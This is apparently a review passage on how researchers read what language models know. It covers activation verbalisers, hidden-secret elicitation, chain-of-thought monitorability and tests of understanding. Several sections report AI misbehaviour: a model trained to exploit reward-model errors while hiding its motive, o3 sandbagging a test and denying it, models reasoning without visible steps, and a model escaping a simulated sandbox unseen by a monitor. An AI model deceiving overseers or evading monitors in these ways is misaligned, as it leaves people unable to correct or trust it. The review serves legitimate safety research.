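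Anthropic also tested whether an AI auditor could find a hidden motive that had been trained into a version of Haiku 3.5. The model had learned from an invented academic paper that reward models have 52 peculiar preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, and had then learned to satisfy most of them while hiding the reason. The auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting reward models' errors. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12–15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The choice of layer mattered, because autoencoders that read a later layer produced descriptions of individual preferences but not of the motive behind them.

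### Reading the model or reading its input

A description of a model's activations can be correct without revealing anything about the model. Activations contain much information about the input text, so a verbaliser may reconstruct that text and comment on it as any reader could. Researchers call this *text inversion*. It doesn't help an auditor, who already has the text and could ask an ordinary language model about it.

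Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed that this could explain earlier successes. They tested a verbaliser trained on questions about a target's instructions, the first type of data that the oracles also use. It had to answer questions about facts, such as which currency a country uses, from the target's activations. The table gives its average accuracy on six kinds of fact when the target was the small model Llama 3.1 8B:

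| What the answering model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The target's activations | 64% |
| The original text | 64% |
| Text that a third model had reconstructed from the activations | 64% |

The result shows that a good score on these questions is no evidence that the verbaliser does more than reconstruct text, though it does not prove that the verbaliser works this way.

The verbaliser's answers may also come from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues taught the target about invented people with invented tastes, and a verbaliser that had not learned about them never gave a correct answer. When they instead taught only the verbaliser, it gave the "right" answer 12–45% of the time, depending on the question. A faithful verbaliser would have scored zero, because the target knew nothing about these people. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these could be lucky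 guesses, but even the guesses drew on things that only the verbaliser had learned.

Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did better on a similar test with invented people, even though they had not learned about those people either. Wider training therefore seems to help a verbaliser read what the target has added to the text. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) went further and wrote training questions meant to make text inversion useless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a model's written reasoning into two parts and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations there. Replacing the older questions with these raised a combined test score from 0.244 to 0.310, where guessing gives 0. Adding several other changes raised the score to 0.435.

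Bauer and colleagues' best evidence against text inversion comes from asking why the model Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Even the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 when it read the activations at the last 50 tokens, better than Qwen3-8B did with the full text. With only the final token, the oracle scored 1.26. Bauer and colleagues still found that oracles often make things up, and that in many cases one could learn as much by reading the written reasoning.

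Repeated sampling can filter out some mistakes. In a version of the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and kept only answers that at least eight samples gave, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer. Agreement is less reassuring when a verbaliser has a consistent bias, because it may repeat the same mistake every time.

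Text inversion is also a problem for the findings about suspicions of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe what the model believed, so they checked whether the measured suspicions changed when they should. They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic, such as by turning a chemistry exam question into a casual request from someone in a lab. The measured suspicions fell or stayed the same. But a verbaliser that only reconstructed the text and reported that it looked like a test would have produced the same pattern, and would also have found more suspicions in tests than in real use.

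In a third, more convincing check, the researchers changed the target's activations directly, along a direction they had found by comparing a prompt that mentions testing with one that does not. On all six tests they tried, pushing towards "this is a test" raised the measured suspicions, and pushing away lowered them. The prompts had not changed, so the verbaliser was probably responding to something inside the model. However, the push could also have changed what the model wrote, and the verbaliser might have responded to that.

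In the contest with the hidden motive, the verbaliser began as a copy of the target, so it had also learned about the invented paper. When a description mentioned reward models, the idea may have come from the verbaliser's weights instead of the activations. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find out what the target has learned, since the copy learned the same thing, but it does matter if the auditor claims that the motive was active at a particular moment.

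### Starting from false descriptions

Researchers tested whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions by training two natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used Anthropic's published code and a fifth as many documents. The autoencoders differed only in the summaries used for the warm start. Claude described the passages as usual for one autoencoder, but had to make every statement false for the other. For example, it described an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles as tracing the craft to fishing villages in 14th-century Portugal.

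Another model then judged which of the finished verbalisers' statements were true of the text:

| | FVE after warm start | FVE after full training | True statements after warm start | True statements after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one, even though more than 99% of its statements were implausible descriptions of the text. Training on reconstruction also made the ordinary verbaliser less truthful than it was after the warm start.

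The reconstructor can recover activations from false descriptions because it needs only a consistent link between words and activations. If the verbaliser always wrote "Portugal" for texts about Latin America, the reconstructor could learn to decode it. The descriptions also usually ended by correctly quoting the last word of the passage, even when they began with something false. That word may provide much of the information the reconstructor needs. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each ordinary summary reached an FVE of 0.67.

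Training did remove material that had no use. When Claude ended every summary with the Roman senator Cato's call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the verbaliser's output within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. A statement that never varies gives the reconstructor no information, though even a false statement can be very informative if it varies with the text.

The small model's descriptions were much less accurate than those for Opus 4.6, so the result may not carry over in full. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, the shares of true claims were:

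| Type of claim | Example | True |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns Korean dynastic records | 64% |
| Entity | It mentions a particular king | 28% |
| Detail | It contains a particular quotation | 24% |

The comparison is rough because different models did the judging in the two projects. But the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's descriptions were far more truthful than those from either version for the small model, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. A developer therefore cannot use the FVE to tell how far to trust the descriptions.

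Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend paying attention to themes rather than details, and to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because those claims are more often true. They also found that deleting a true claim harms reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. All these checks concern claims about the input, which anyone can verify. Nobody has measured how often claims about a model's thoughts are true, so they could be more or less reliable than claims about the input.

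### Rewarding truth as well

The obvious remedy is to change the reward. An experiment on a larger open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, first measured what the reconstructor relied on. Replacing names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by 0.072. The reconstructor was getting much of its information from these specific claims, even though the input did not support about 90% of them.

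The experimenter then added a second term to the reward, the share of names and numbers in a description that also occur in the input. If a description mentions Jake and the number 17, and only Jake appears in the input, this share is 0.5. Over 800 further training steps, the average share rose from 0.124 to 0.417. The FVE barely changed (from 0.413 to 0.419), so accurate details can evidently convey the information as well as false ones. Language models acting as judges preferred the new descriptions to the old ones 83.6% of the time.

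But the new term rewards the verbaliser for text inversion, that is, for recovering the input more faithfully. It cannot be used to check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested, because that suspicion appears nowhere in the text. A verbaliser that gets names and numbers right might even be more dangerous, if readers assumed from its accuracy about the text that it was also right about the model's thoughts.

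Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have tried a smaller change. Their reward uses the logarithm of the reconstruction error, which is left over from an earlier version of the method. When they removed the logarithm in informal experiments, training was slower, but the descriptions were better written and more coherent at the same FVE. They have not reported whether the descriptions were also truer.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

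Interpretability researchers had long hoped to go beyond descriptions by breaking a network into understandable parts, such as the features found by sparse autoencoders, and explaining how those parts produce its behaviour. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from such ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems of direct practical use. Anthropic's team followed a year later and now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

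Part of the reason is that developers can learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also has more incidents of unwanted behaviour to investigate, and those investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

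The other part is that researchers have found it workable to translate activations into text, but difficult to give a complete account of a network's mechanisms. In May 2026 Anthropic still considered that natural language autoencoders required too much computation for large-scale monitoring. At about 500 tokens per description, describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens. By December, Anthropic was beginning to base its monitors for models in use on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

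## Can a system say what it knows when asked?

The simplest way to find out what a model knows is to ask it, which requires no access to its activations. But the model may use knowledge it cannot put into words, as the chick sexers did. Training may have taught it to deny something it could easily state. It may also give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. These failures can look alike from outside, but they need different remedies.

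### Using a rule without being able to state it

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested for the first kind of failure with rules that anyone could put into words (*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*). They gave a model 32 short strings of words, each labelled "True" or "False" by a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'", then asked it to label a new string or state the rule.

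GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, needed extra training before it could label strings reliably. It was then right more than 90% of the time on ten rules, even on strings altered to test whether it had learned a slightly different rule, for instance by misspelling the key word. When asked to state the rule, it failed in all 200 cases. For seven of the ten rules, training it on correct statements of the other nine made no difference. The examples in the prompt held enough information, since a person could work out even the hardest rule from 16 of them.

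With no extra training, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time on the three rules it applied best, compared with 7% for the original GPT-3 on its own best three. Most of this work dates from 2023, so GPT-3's failure is weak evidence about current models.

GPT-4's success is also hard to interpret. It could have worked out the rule from the examples it was shown, as any reader could, without using any knowledge of how it labelled strings itself. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish this from GPT-4 describing its own labelling process.

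Other researchers removed this problem by leaving the examples out of the prompt. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and others trained models on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The models could then identify the city as Paris, although no training example had named it. The method was unreliable, especially with small models and complicated patterns. In 2025 Jan Betley and others trained some models to choose risky gambles and others to write insecure code, using examples that did not describe these habits. The first group afterwards described themselves as inclined to take risks, and the second described their code as insecure.

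*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an experiment by Plunkett and others, who trained models to weigh several features in a decision according to randomly generated weights. The models reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models are unlikely to have guessed them from general knowledge.

So models can put some of what they have learned into words without having read a description of it. But "Paris" and "risk-seeking" are existing terms, and these experiments don't show whether a model could describe a judgement that people have no ready-made words for, such as what makes a particular story feel new.

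### Self-knowledge or good guessing?

*Privileged access* means knowing one's own state in a way that others cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without having to watch their own behaviour. To test a model for it, researchers compare the model with an outsider that has the same evidence:

advantage = accuracy of the model about itself − accuracy of the best outsider

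For example, a model can sometimes tell from text it has just written whether its *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its output is, was high or low. A different model that reads the same text can tell equally well, so the first model has no advantage, and its correct answers are not evidence of self-knowledge.

Binder and others trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from a record of it. The first model predicted more accurately. Song and others, however, found that a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched the probabilities it gave those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews both experiments, calls the evidence mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models do have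 privileged access to how they would act, but that doing well on one such task does not readily carry over to others.

Singh and colleagues re-examined some of the positive results. In one original experiment, a model read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". The experimenters sorted the sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, showed the model some examples from each group, and asked it to sort new ones. The model sorted them well, apparently by consulting its own activations.

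Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that saw only the input words, as represented before the network's layers process them. The classifier did at least as well as the model. The researchers then sorted the sentences into two groups using a direction in the model's activations that was unrelated to the sentences' meaning. The right answers still depended on the activations, but the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always naming the larger group.

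They found the same problem when testing whether models could report conflicts between their own knowledge and a prompt, such as one saying that the capital of France is Rome. Llama 3 70B had to sort the cases into three groups by how strongly it held the true belief. It was right 46% of the time. A classifier given only the two names, "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time, even though its input didn't show that there was a conflict.

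A stronger test changes the model's activations directly, so the model can't infer the answer from its input. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey told Claude models that he might inject a "thought", and on some trials he changed their activations by adding a direction that represents a concept. The models sometimes detected the injection and rarely reported one when there had been none. Lindsey concluded that they have a limited, functional kind of introspective awareness, but warned that models often make up claims about their mental states.

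Singh and colleagues objected that the models might have noticed only that something was odd. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B had passed the original test, but they often reported an injection on these trials too. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish the two kinds of trial.

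The researchers had no access to the activations of the Claude models that Lindsey tested, so those models might do better. A model that reports when something unusual is happening inside it, whatever the source, could also be useful to an auditor. But the auditor would usually want to know what the unusual thing is, and Singh and colleagues cite Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that models detect an injection without being able to identify the concept.

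Singh and colleagues also require that the model represent its own state as a state. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could be very accurate without meeting this condition. The condition matters when deciding whether to call a report introspection, but an auditor doesn't need it as long as the reports are reliable in the cases that matter.

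### Facts a model has learned to deny

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied the second kind of failure. They trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it:

| Secret | How the model uses it | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| A word: "gold", "moon" or "flag" | Gives hints in a guessing game | 300 conversations |
| An encoded instruction, such as to answer in Polish | Obeys it without revealing it | 43,000 examples |
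| Whether the user is a man or a woman | Gives advice to suit | 500 examples |

The training data never stated the word or the user's gender, so the models had to infer them. The researchers checked that each model used its secret, for instance by asking the third model questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender.

A smaller model then acted as auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had one guess, or five for the encoded instruction. In some trials it saw an ordinary exchange that might contain clues. In others it saw an exchange in which somebody had asked for the secret directly, and the model being audited had usually refused or denied knowing anything.

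Some of the auditor's methods used activations. One converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would be most likely to produce if it stopped at that layer. Another lists the active features of a sparse autoencoder. On ordinary exchanges, both usually helped the auditor. The same information from the model before its secret training gave little or no help, so the clues came from what that training had added.

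For direct questions, the best methods used only text. The model either continued a passage in which the disclosure had already begun or wrote the user's side of the conversation instead of its own. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Reading activations helped less, partly because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret, so the activations at that moment may not contain it.

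No method worked well for the secret word. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and the text methods did noticeably better when the researchers asked for it in another language.

The text methods probably work because the models were trained to deny the secret only when answering as an assistant. These methods cannot help if a model is unable to put what it knows into words. Sherburn and colleagues' GPT-3 had never been trained to deny anything, and it still could not complete a correct statement of its rule.

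It is unclear how far these results apply to secrets that nobody deliberately trained into a model. Models do withhold information without such training. Cywiński and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a test and then denied it, and others in which models used leaked answers without saying so. But their own models learned each secret in a single, narrow round of training. Knowledge that builds up over a model's whole training may be spread more widely through the network and be harder to extract.

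The results depend heavily on how the models are trained. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers trained the word and gender models only on data related to the secret. This meant the models' activations were always biased towards the secret, which made methods that read activations seem far more effective for the secret word than they were. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

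The auditor also had the advantage of knowing that there was a secret and what kind, which a real auditor would not know. Any model made to continue a passage that begins to reveal a secret will produce something. A real auditor would have no known secret to compare the output with, and so would need other evidence that the model had not invented it.

### When the written reasoning leaves something out

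Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The model can build on this text, known as a *chain of thought*, as it works out its answer. But experiments have shown that the text often isn't a full account of why the model answered as it did.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and others gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models then tended to choose the first answer to new questions and gave other reasons for their choices. In later experiments that *Agentic Large Language Models* describes, researchers planted hints in the prompt. The models used the hints, but only a minority of their written reasoning mentioned this. Singh and colleagues compare such results with human psychology, including Nisbett and Wilson's work, and add that people's sense of how well they have memorised something can come from familiarity alone. One advantage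 of studying models, they point out, is that researchers can observe everything that happens inside them.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between asking which steps a model took and asking why it gave its answer. A model that needs to write out a long calculation has to show at least some of the steps, but a hint can sway its answer without being written down. The text may therefore record the calculation well and still leave out the reason for the answer.

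Even so, written reasoning has been one of the best sources of information about what models are doing. Developers often have one model monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors did far worse when they saw only actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning revealed more. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gave another reason for confidence in written reasoning, because models that cannot control what they write there will find it hard to hide anything in it.

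### Hard problems without visible steps

By the end of 2026 both reasons for confidence were weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

The Institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out a topic when told to, though this was still difficult to keep up over tens of thousands of words.

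*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar figure with a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles and programming. It measures each task by how long it takes a human, and estimates the task length at which Astra is right half the time when it must answer at once. The likely range is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. The same researchers had expected about seven minutes by 2028, based on data up to April 2026.

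The estimate is rough because Astra got almost everything right on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, which left too few hard ones to show where it starts to fail. When the researchers fitted the curve to the real short-answer tasks alone, the halfway point came out at two and a half hours. They thought this implausible, so they added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This brought the estimate down to 19 minutes. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 13 minutes to more than an hour and a half. The improvement does not depend on the imaginary tasks. On one set of competition mathematics problems, for instance, GPT-5.5 got 39% right and Astra got 77%.

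Astra's score on those problems rose by another 12 percentage points when the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after the question. The numbers give the network more places to compute before it answers. They contain no reasoning, so even a monitor that read every word could not use them to determine how Astra solved the problem.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes at OpenAI. They found that the ability to reason without writing improves as *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before any further training:

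perplexity = e^(average of −ln P(the token that actually comes next))

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Some changes to the network's design improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning shows.

The first stage of training aims to lower perplexity, so developers can't easily avoid this effect while making models more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link and calls on all the leading developers to publish their figures.

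These studies measure what models can do when researchers forbid them to write out their steps or tell them what to leave out. A model that can solve a problem without written steps may still write them when allowed to. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor. According to 凤凰网, the Institute gives no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

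There is some evidence that the change goes beyond such tests. According to OpenAI's documentation for Astra, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, the model often writes shorter reasoning that omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs.

Monitors that see only a model's actions are also missing more. In one of the Institute's tests, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of trials in which it refused to try. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

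## How can one tell whether a system understands or only performs well?

When testers cannot rely on a model's account of its own reasoning, they have to go by how well it performs. Philosophers have argued since 1950 about whether good performance is enough to show understanding.

### Three thought experiments

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to work out which is which. Turing thought a machine that played well enough would deserve the same credit as a person. Nobody can observe anyone else's thoughts, so people have no better evidence about one another than what they say and do.

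The philosopher John Searle replied in 1980 with the Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He uses the rules to match the characters by their shapes and passes back excellent answers in Chinese. He does everything that a computer running the same program would do, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

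The best-known reply, which is still disputed, is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system of man, rule book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the book and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still not understand a word. But people can have abilities they cannot report on, as the chick sexers did, so the man's sincere denial may not settle whether the process he carries out amounts to understanding.

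Ned Block, another philosopher, described a different machine in 1981. Its programmers have written a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would do well in Turing's game, but all the intelligence in its answers comes from the programmers. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

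Nobody could build such a machine. If the interrogator can choose among 1,000 remarks at each turn, a ten-turn conversation needs about 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, stored replies. A real system that answers well in new conversations must therefore be reusing something it has learned. That could be the rule people have in mind, or a shortcut that happens to work on the test questions.

### What a test could detect

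By stipulation, Searle's room gives the same answers as a Chinese speaker. No test of its answers could show whether it has the conscious understanding that he meant. A tester needs a narrower claim that predicts something. Suppose two systems get the same mark in an exam and only one of them understands the subject. If the difference matters in practice, it should show up outside the exam. One would expect the system that understands to:

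- stay right when the wording changes and the problem does not;
- use the concepts that it can define;
- keep track internally of the situation its data came from, and draw on this in new tasks;
- reach its right answers by a rule that holds generally.

Researchers have tested each of these predictions. Block's machine would pass any test of wording or use because its list covers every conversation. Someone would have to look inside to discover that it relies on a list.

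### Changing the wording

The best-known tests of wording use GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school mathematics problems. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and others turned 100 of these into templates and made 50 new versions of each, with different names and numbers. A problem in which Sophie buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils might become one in which Omar buys 7 boxes of 16. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the new versions. They also found that adding one irrelevant clause to a problem cut accuracy by up to 65%. They took these results as evidence that the models were not really reasoning.

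The evidence from changed names and numbers turned out to be weaker than it looked. With only 100 original problems, a model that gets 80% of them right has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models and fitted this formula to each one's answers:

log-odds of a right answer = ease of the original problem + a · (1 for a new version, 0 for an original) + b · γ

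γ adds up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the problem, so each extra digit adds about one. For Sophie's pencils it is 1.78 and for Omar's 2.05. If changing the surface hurts the model, a is negative. If larger numbers hurt it, b is negative.

Without γ in the formula, *a* differed significantly from zero for only eight of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and his co-workers had said, and the larger numbers accounted for half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the difference was also no longer significant whenever the researchers changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt, for instance to short Python functions. A modest drop is easy to miss with so few problems, so some other models may have been affected too. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the irrelevant clauses,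 which had caused the largest drops.

These were mostly small models from 2024 or earlier. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems, each in steps from mild to severe. The stronger models handled most rewording and reformatting. When irrelevant material was added to the problems, performance collapsed only for GPT-4o mini, a small older model.

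School mathematics may have become too easy to expose this weakness. The published versions can also end up in training data, and a model could then learn them as it might have learned the originals. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes a way to keep generating new versions with the same final answer, so the original answer key still applies.

### Defining a concept and using it

When asked what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. But when asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that did not rhyme, and it could then tell that it didn't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) named this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

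The definition of *Potemkin understanding* starts from the ways people misunderstand concepts. Let f(x) be 1 if someone counts x as a valid instance of a concept and 0 if not, and let f\* be the correct version. A person who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one, so one question about the definition is enough to reveal it. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if f = f\*. Potemkin understanding means answering all the keystone questions correctly while f differs from f\* somewhere else. Exams designed for people consist largely of keystones, so they are a valid test of a model only if it misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do.

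The researchers used definitions as keystones for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The *potemkin rate* is the share of answers the models got wrong when they then had to use a concept they had defined correctly. On tasks where guessing would be right half the time, the researchers doubled this share, so a rate of 1 means a model did no better than guessing.

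| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

In another test, a model wrote an example of a concept and was then asked, in a separate conversation, whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so 1.5% of the time. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

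An obvious objection is that people fail in this way too. Ryle's poor chess player did, and plenty of students can state a theorem they cannot apply. If so, a definition was never a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. They also tried crediting a model with a concept only if it used the concept correctly several times as well as defining it, and its later answers improved only modestly. These replies answer part of the objection, but they give no scores for people on the same tasks, and their definition of understanding is so strict that one careless slip counts as a failure.

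The same kind of test exists for newer models. It uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. For 400 public puzzles, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, had five models do this and then, in separate conversations, use the rule in five other ways:

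- write a program that carries it out;
- say which of five before-and-after pairs obey it;
- invent a new pair;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before".

The models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63–89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but succeeded at all five other uses for only 21–58% of them. On 50 new puzzles, they succeeded at all five for 1–8%.

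Part of the drop arises because occasional errors add up across tasks. A solver who is right 90% of the time on each of five unrelated tasks gets all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Beger and colleagues therefore retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had once managed every use. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials that tested five different uses once each, and in 20.2% of trials that tested a single use five times. On these puzzles, most of the failures look like ordinary unreliability that repetition would also have exposed.

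They see more direct evidence in the cases where a model wrote a correct program for a rule but got another use of the rule wrong, because those wrong answers agreed with the model's own program only 21% of the time. But a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program, so the figure was almost guaranteed to be low. It adds little to the fact that a model can state a rule correctly and still fail to apply it.

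On the new puzzles, writing the rule as a program was the hardest of the five uses for every model (6–25% correct), and working backwards was the easiest (29–71%). This partly reflects the marking, because a program had to work on many grids and a backwards answer only on one. Still, it is the reverse of what happened with haikus and rhyme schemes. Many textbooks define those, so a model can learn the definitions from what it reads, whereas nobody had written down the rules of the new puzzles.

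The models were also at a disadvantage because most worked at a low reasoning setting and they are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. As with the rhyme schemes, there are no human scores for comparison, since team members tried the new puzzles only in the usual form.

### Looking for a map inside

Under what *MetaOthello* (2026) calls the working definition, a *world model* is an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. The standard example is a network that learned to produce legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being shown a board or told the rules. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that the network's activations represented the state of the board, and that changing this representation changed the moves the network predicted. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in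 World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), even a linear probe can recover the board state if it is trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty.

Legal moves alone are poor evidence that a system has a model of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the discs, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

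Their alternative is to compare longer continuations. Take a corridor of five rooms, with a walker who starts in room 1 and can step left or right:

| Steps so far | Room | Is one step left possible? | Are two steps left possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | Yes | No |
| Right, right | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Right, right, left | 2 | Yes | No |

A network that has learned the corridor must allow the same continuations after the routes in the top and bottom rows, because both end in room 2 (the *compression* test). It must also treat the routes in the top and middle rows differently, although the next step can be left or right in both (the *distinction* test). A network that had learned only that left and right are usually allowed would do well on single steps but fail to tell rooms 2 and 3 apart.

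Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". A perfect score on each test is 1:

| The network learned from | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction (share of true differences found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
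| Shortest routes with varying traffic | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first network found the shortest route for 97% of trips it had never seen. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to under 70%, and with 10% replaced, it fell to under 10%. They also drew the street map that best fitted the routes from the random-walk network. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

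Two years later Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same networks and found that the random-walk network did have a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the network's activations at least 90% of the time. When they changed the activations to put the taxi at another intersection, the network usually chose the correct turn for that intersection. Its mistakes came from losing track of the taxi's position. The activation patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and late in a long trip the pattern for the true position became weak enough for a wrong one to replace it. Strengthening the true pattern raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

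The compression test gave the wrong result for this network. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the network placed both routes at the correct shared intersection, including 94 pairs that had failed the test. Those pairs failed because the continuations led the network into the kind of long trip on which it gets lost. The test's result does hold for the other two networks, where the same method could read the position reliably for only 13% and 17% of intersections. So the network that found the shortest routes had one of the worst maps.

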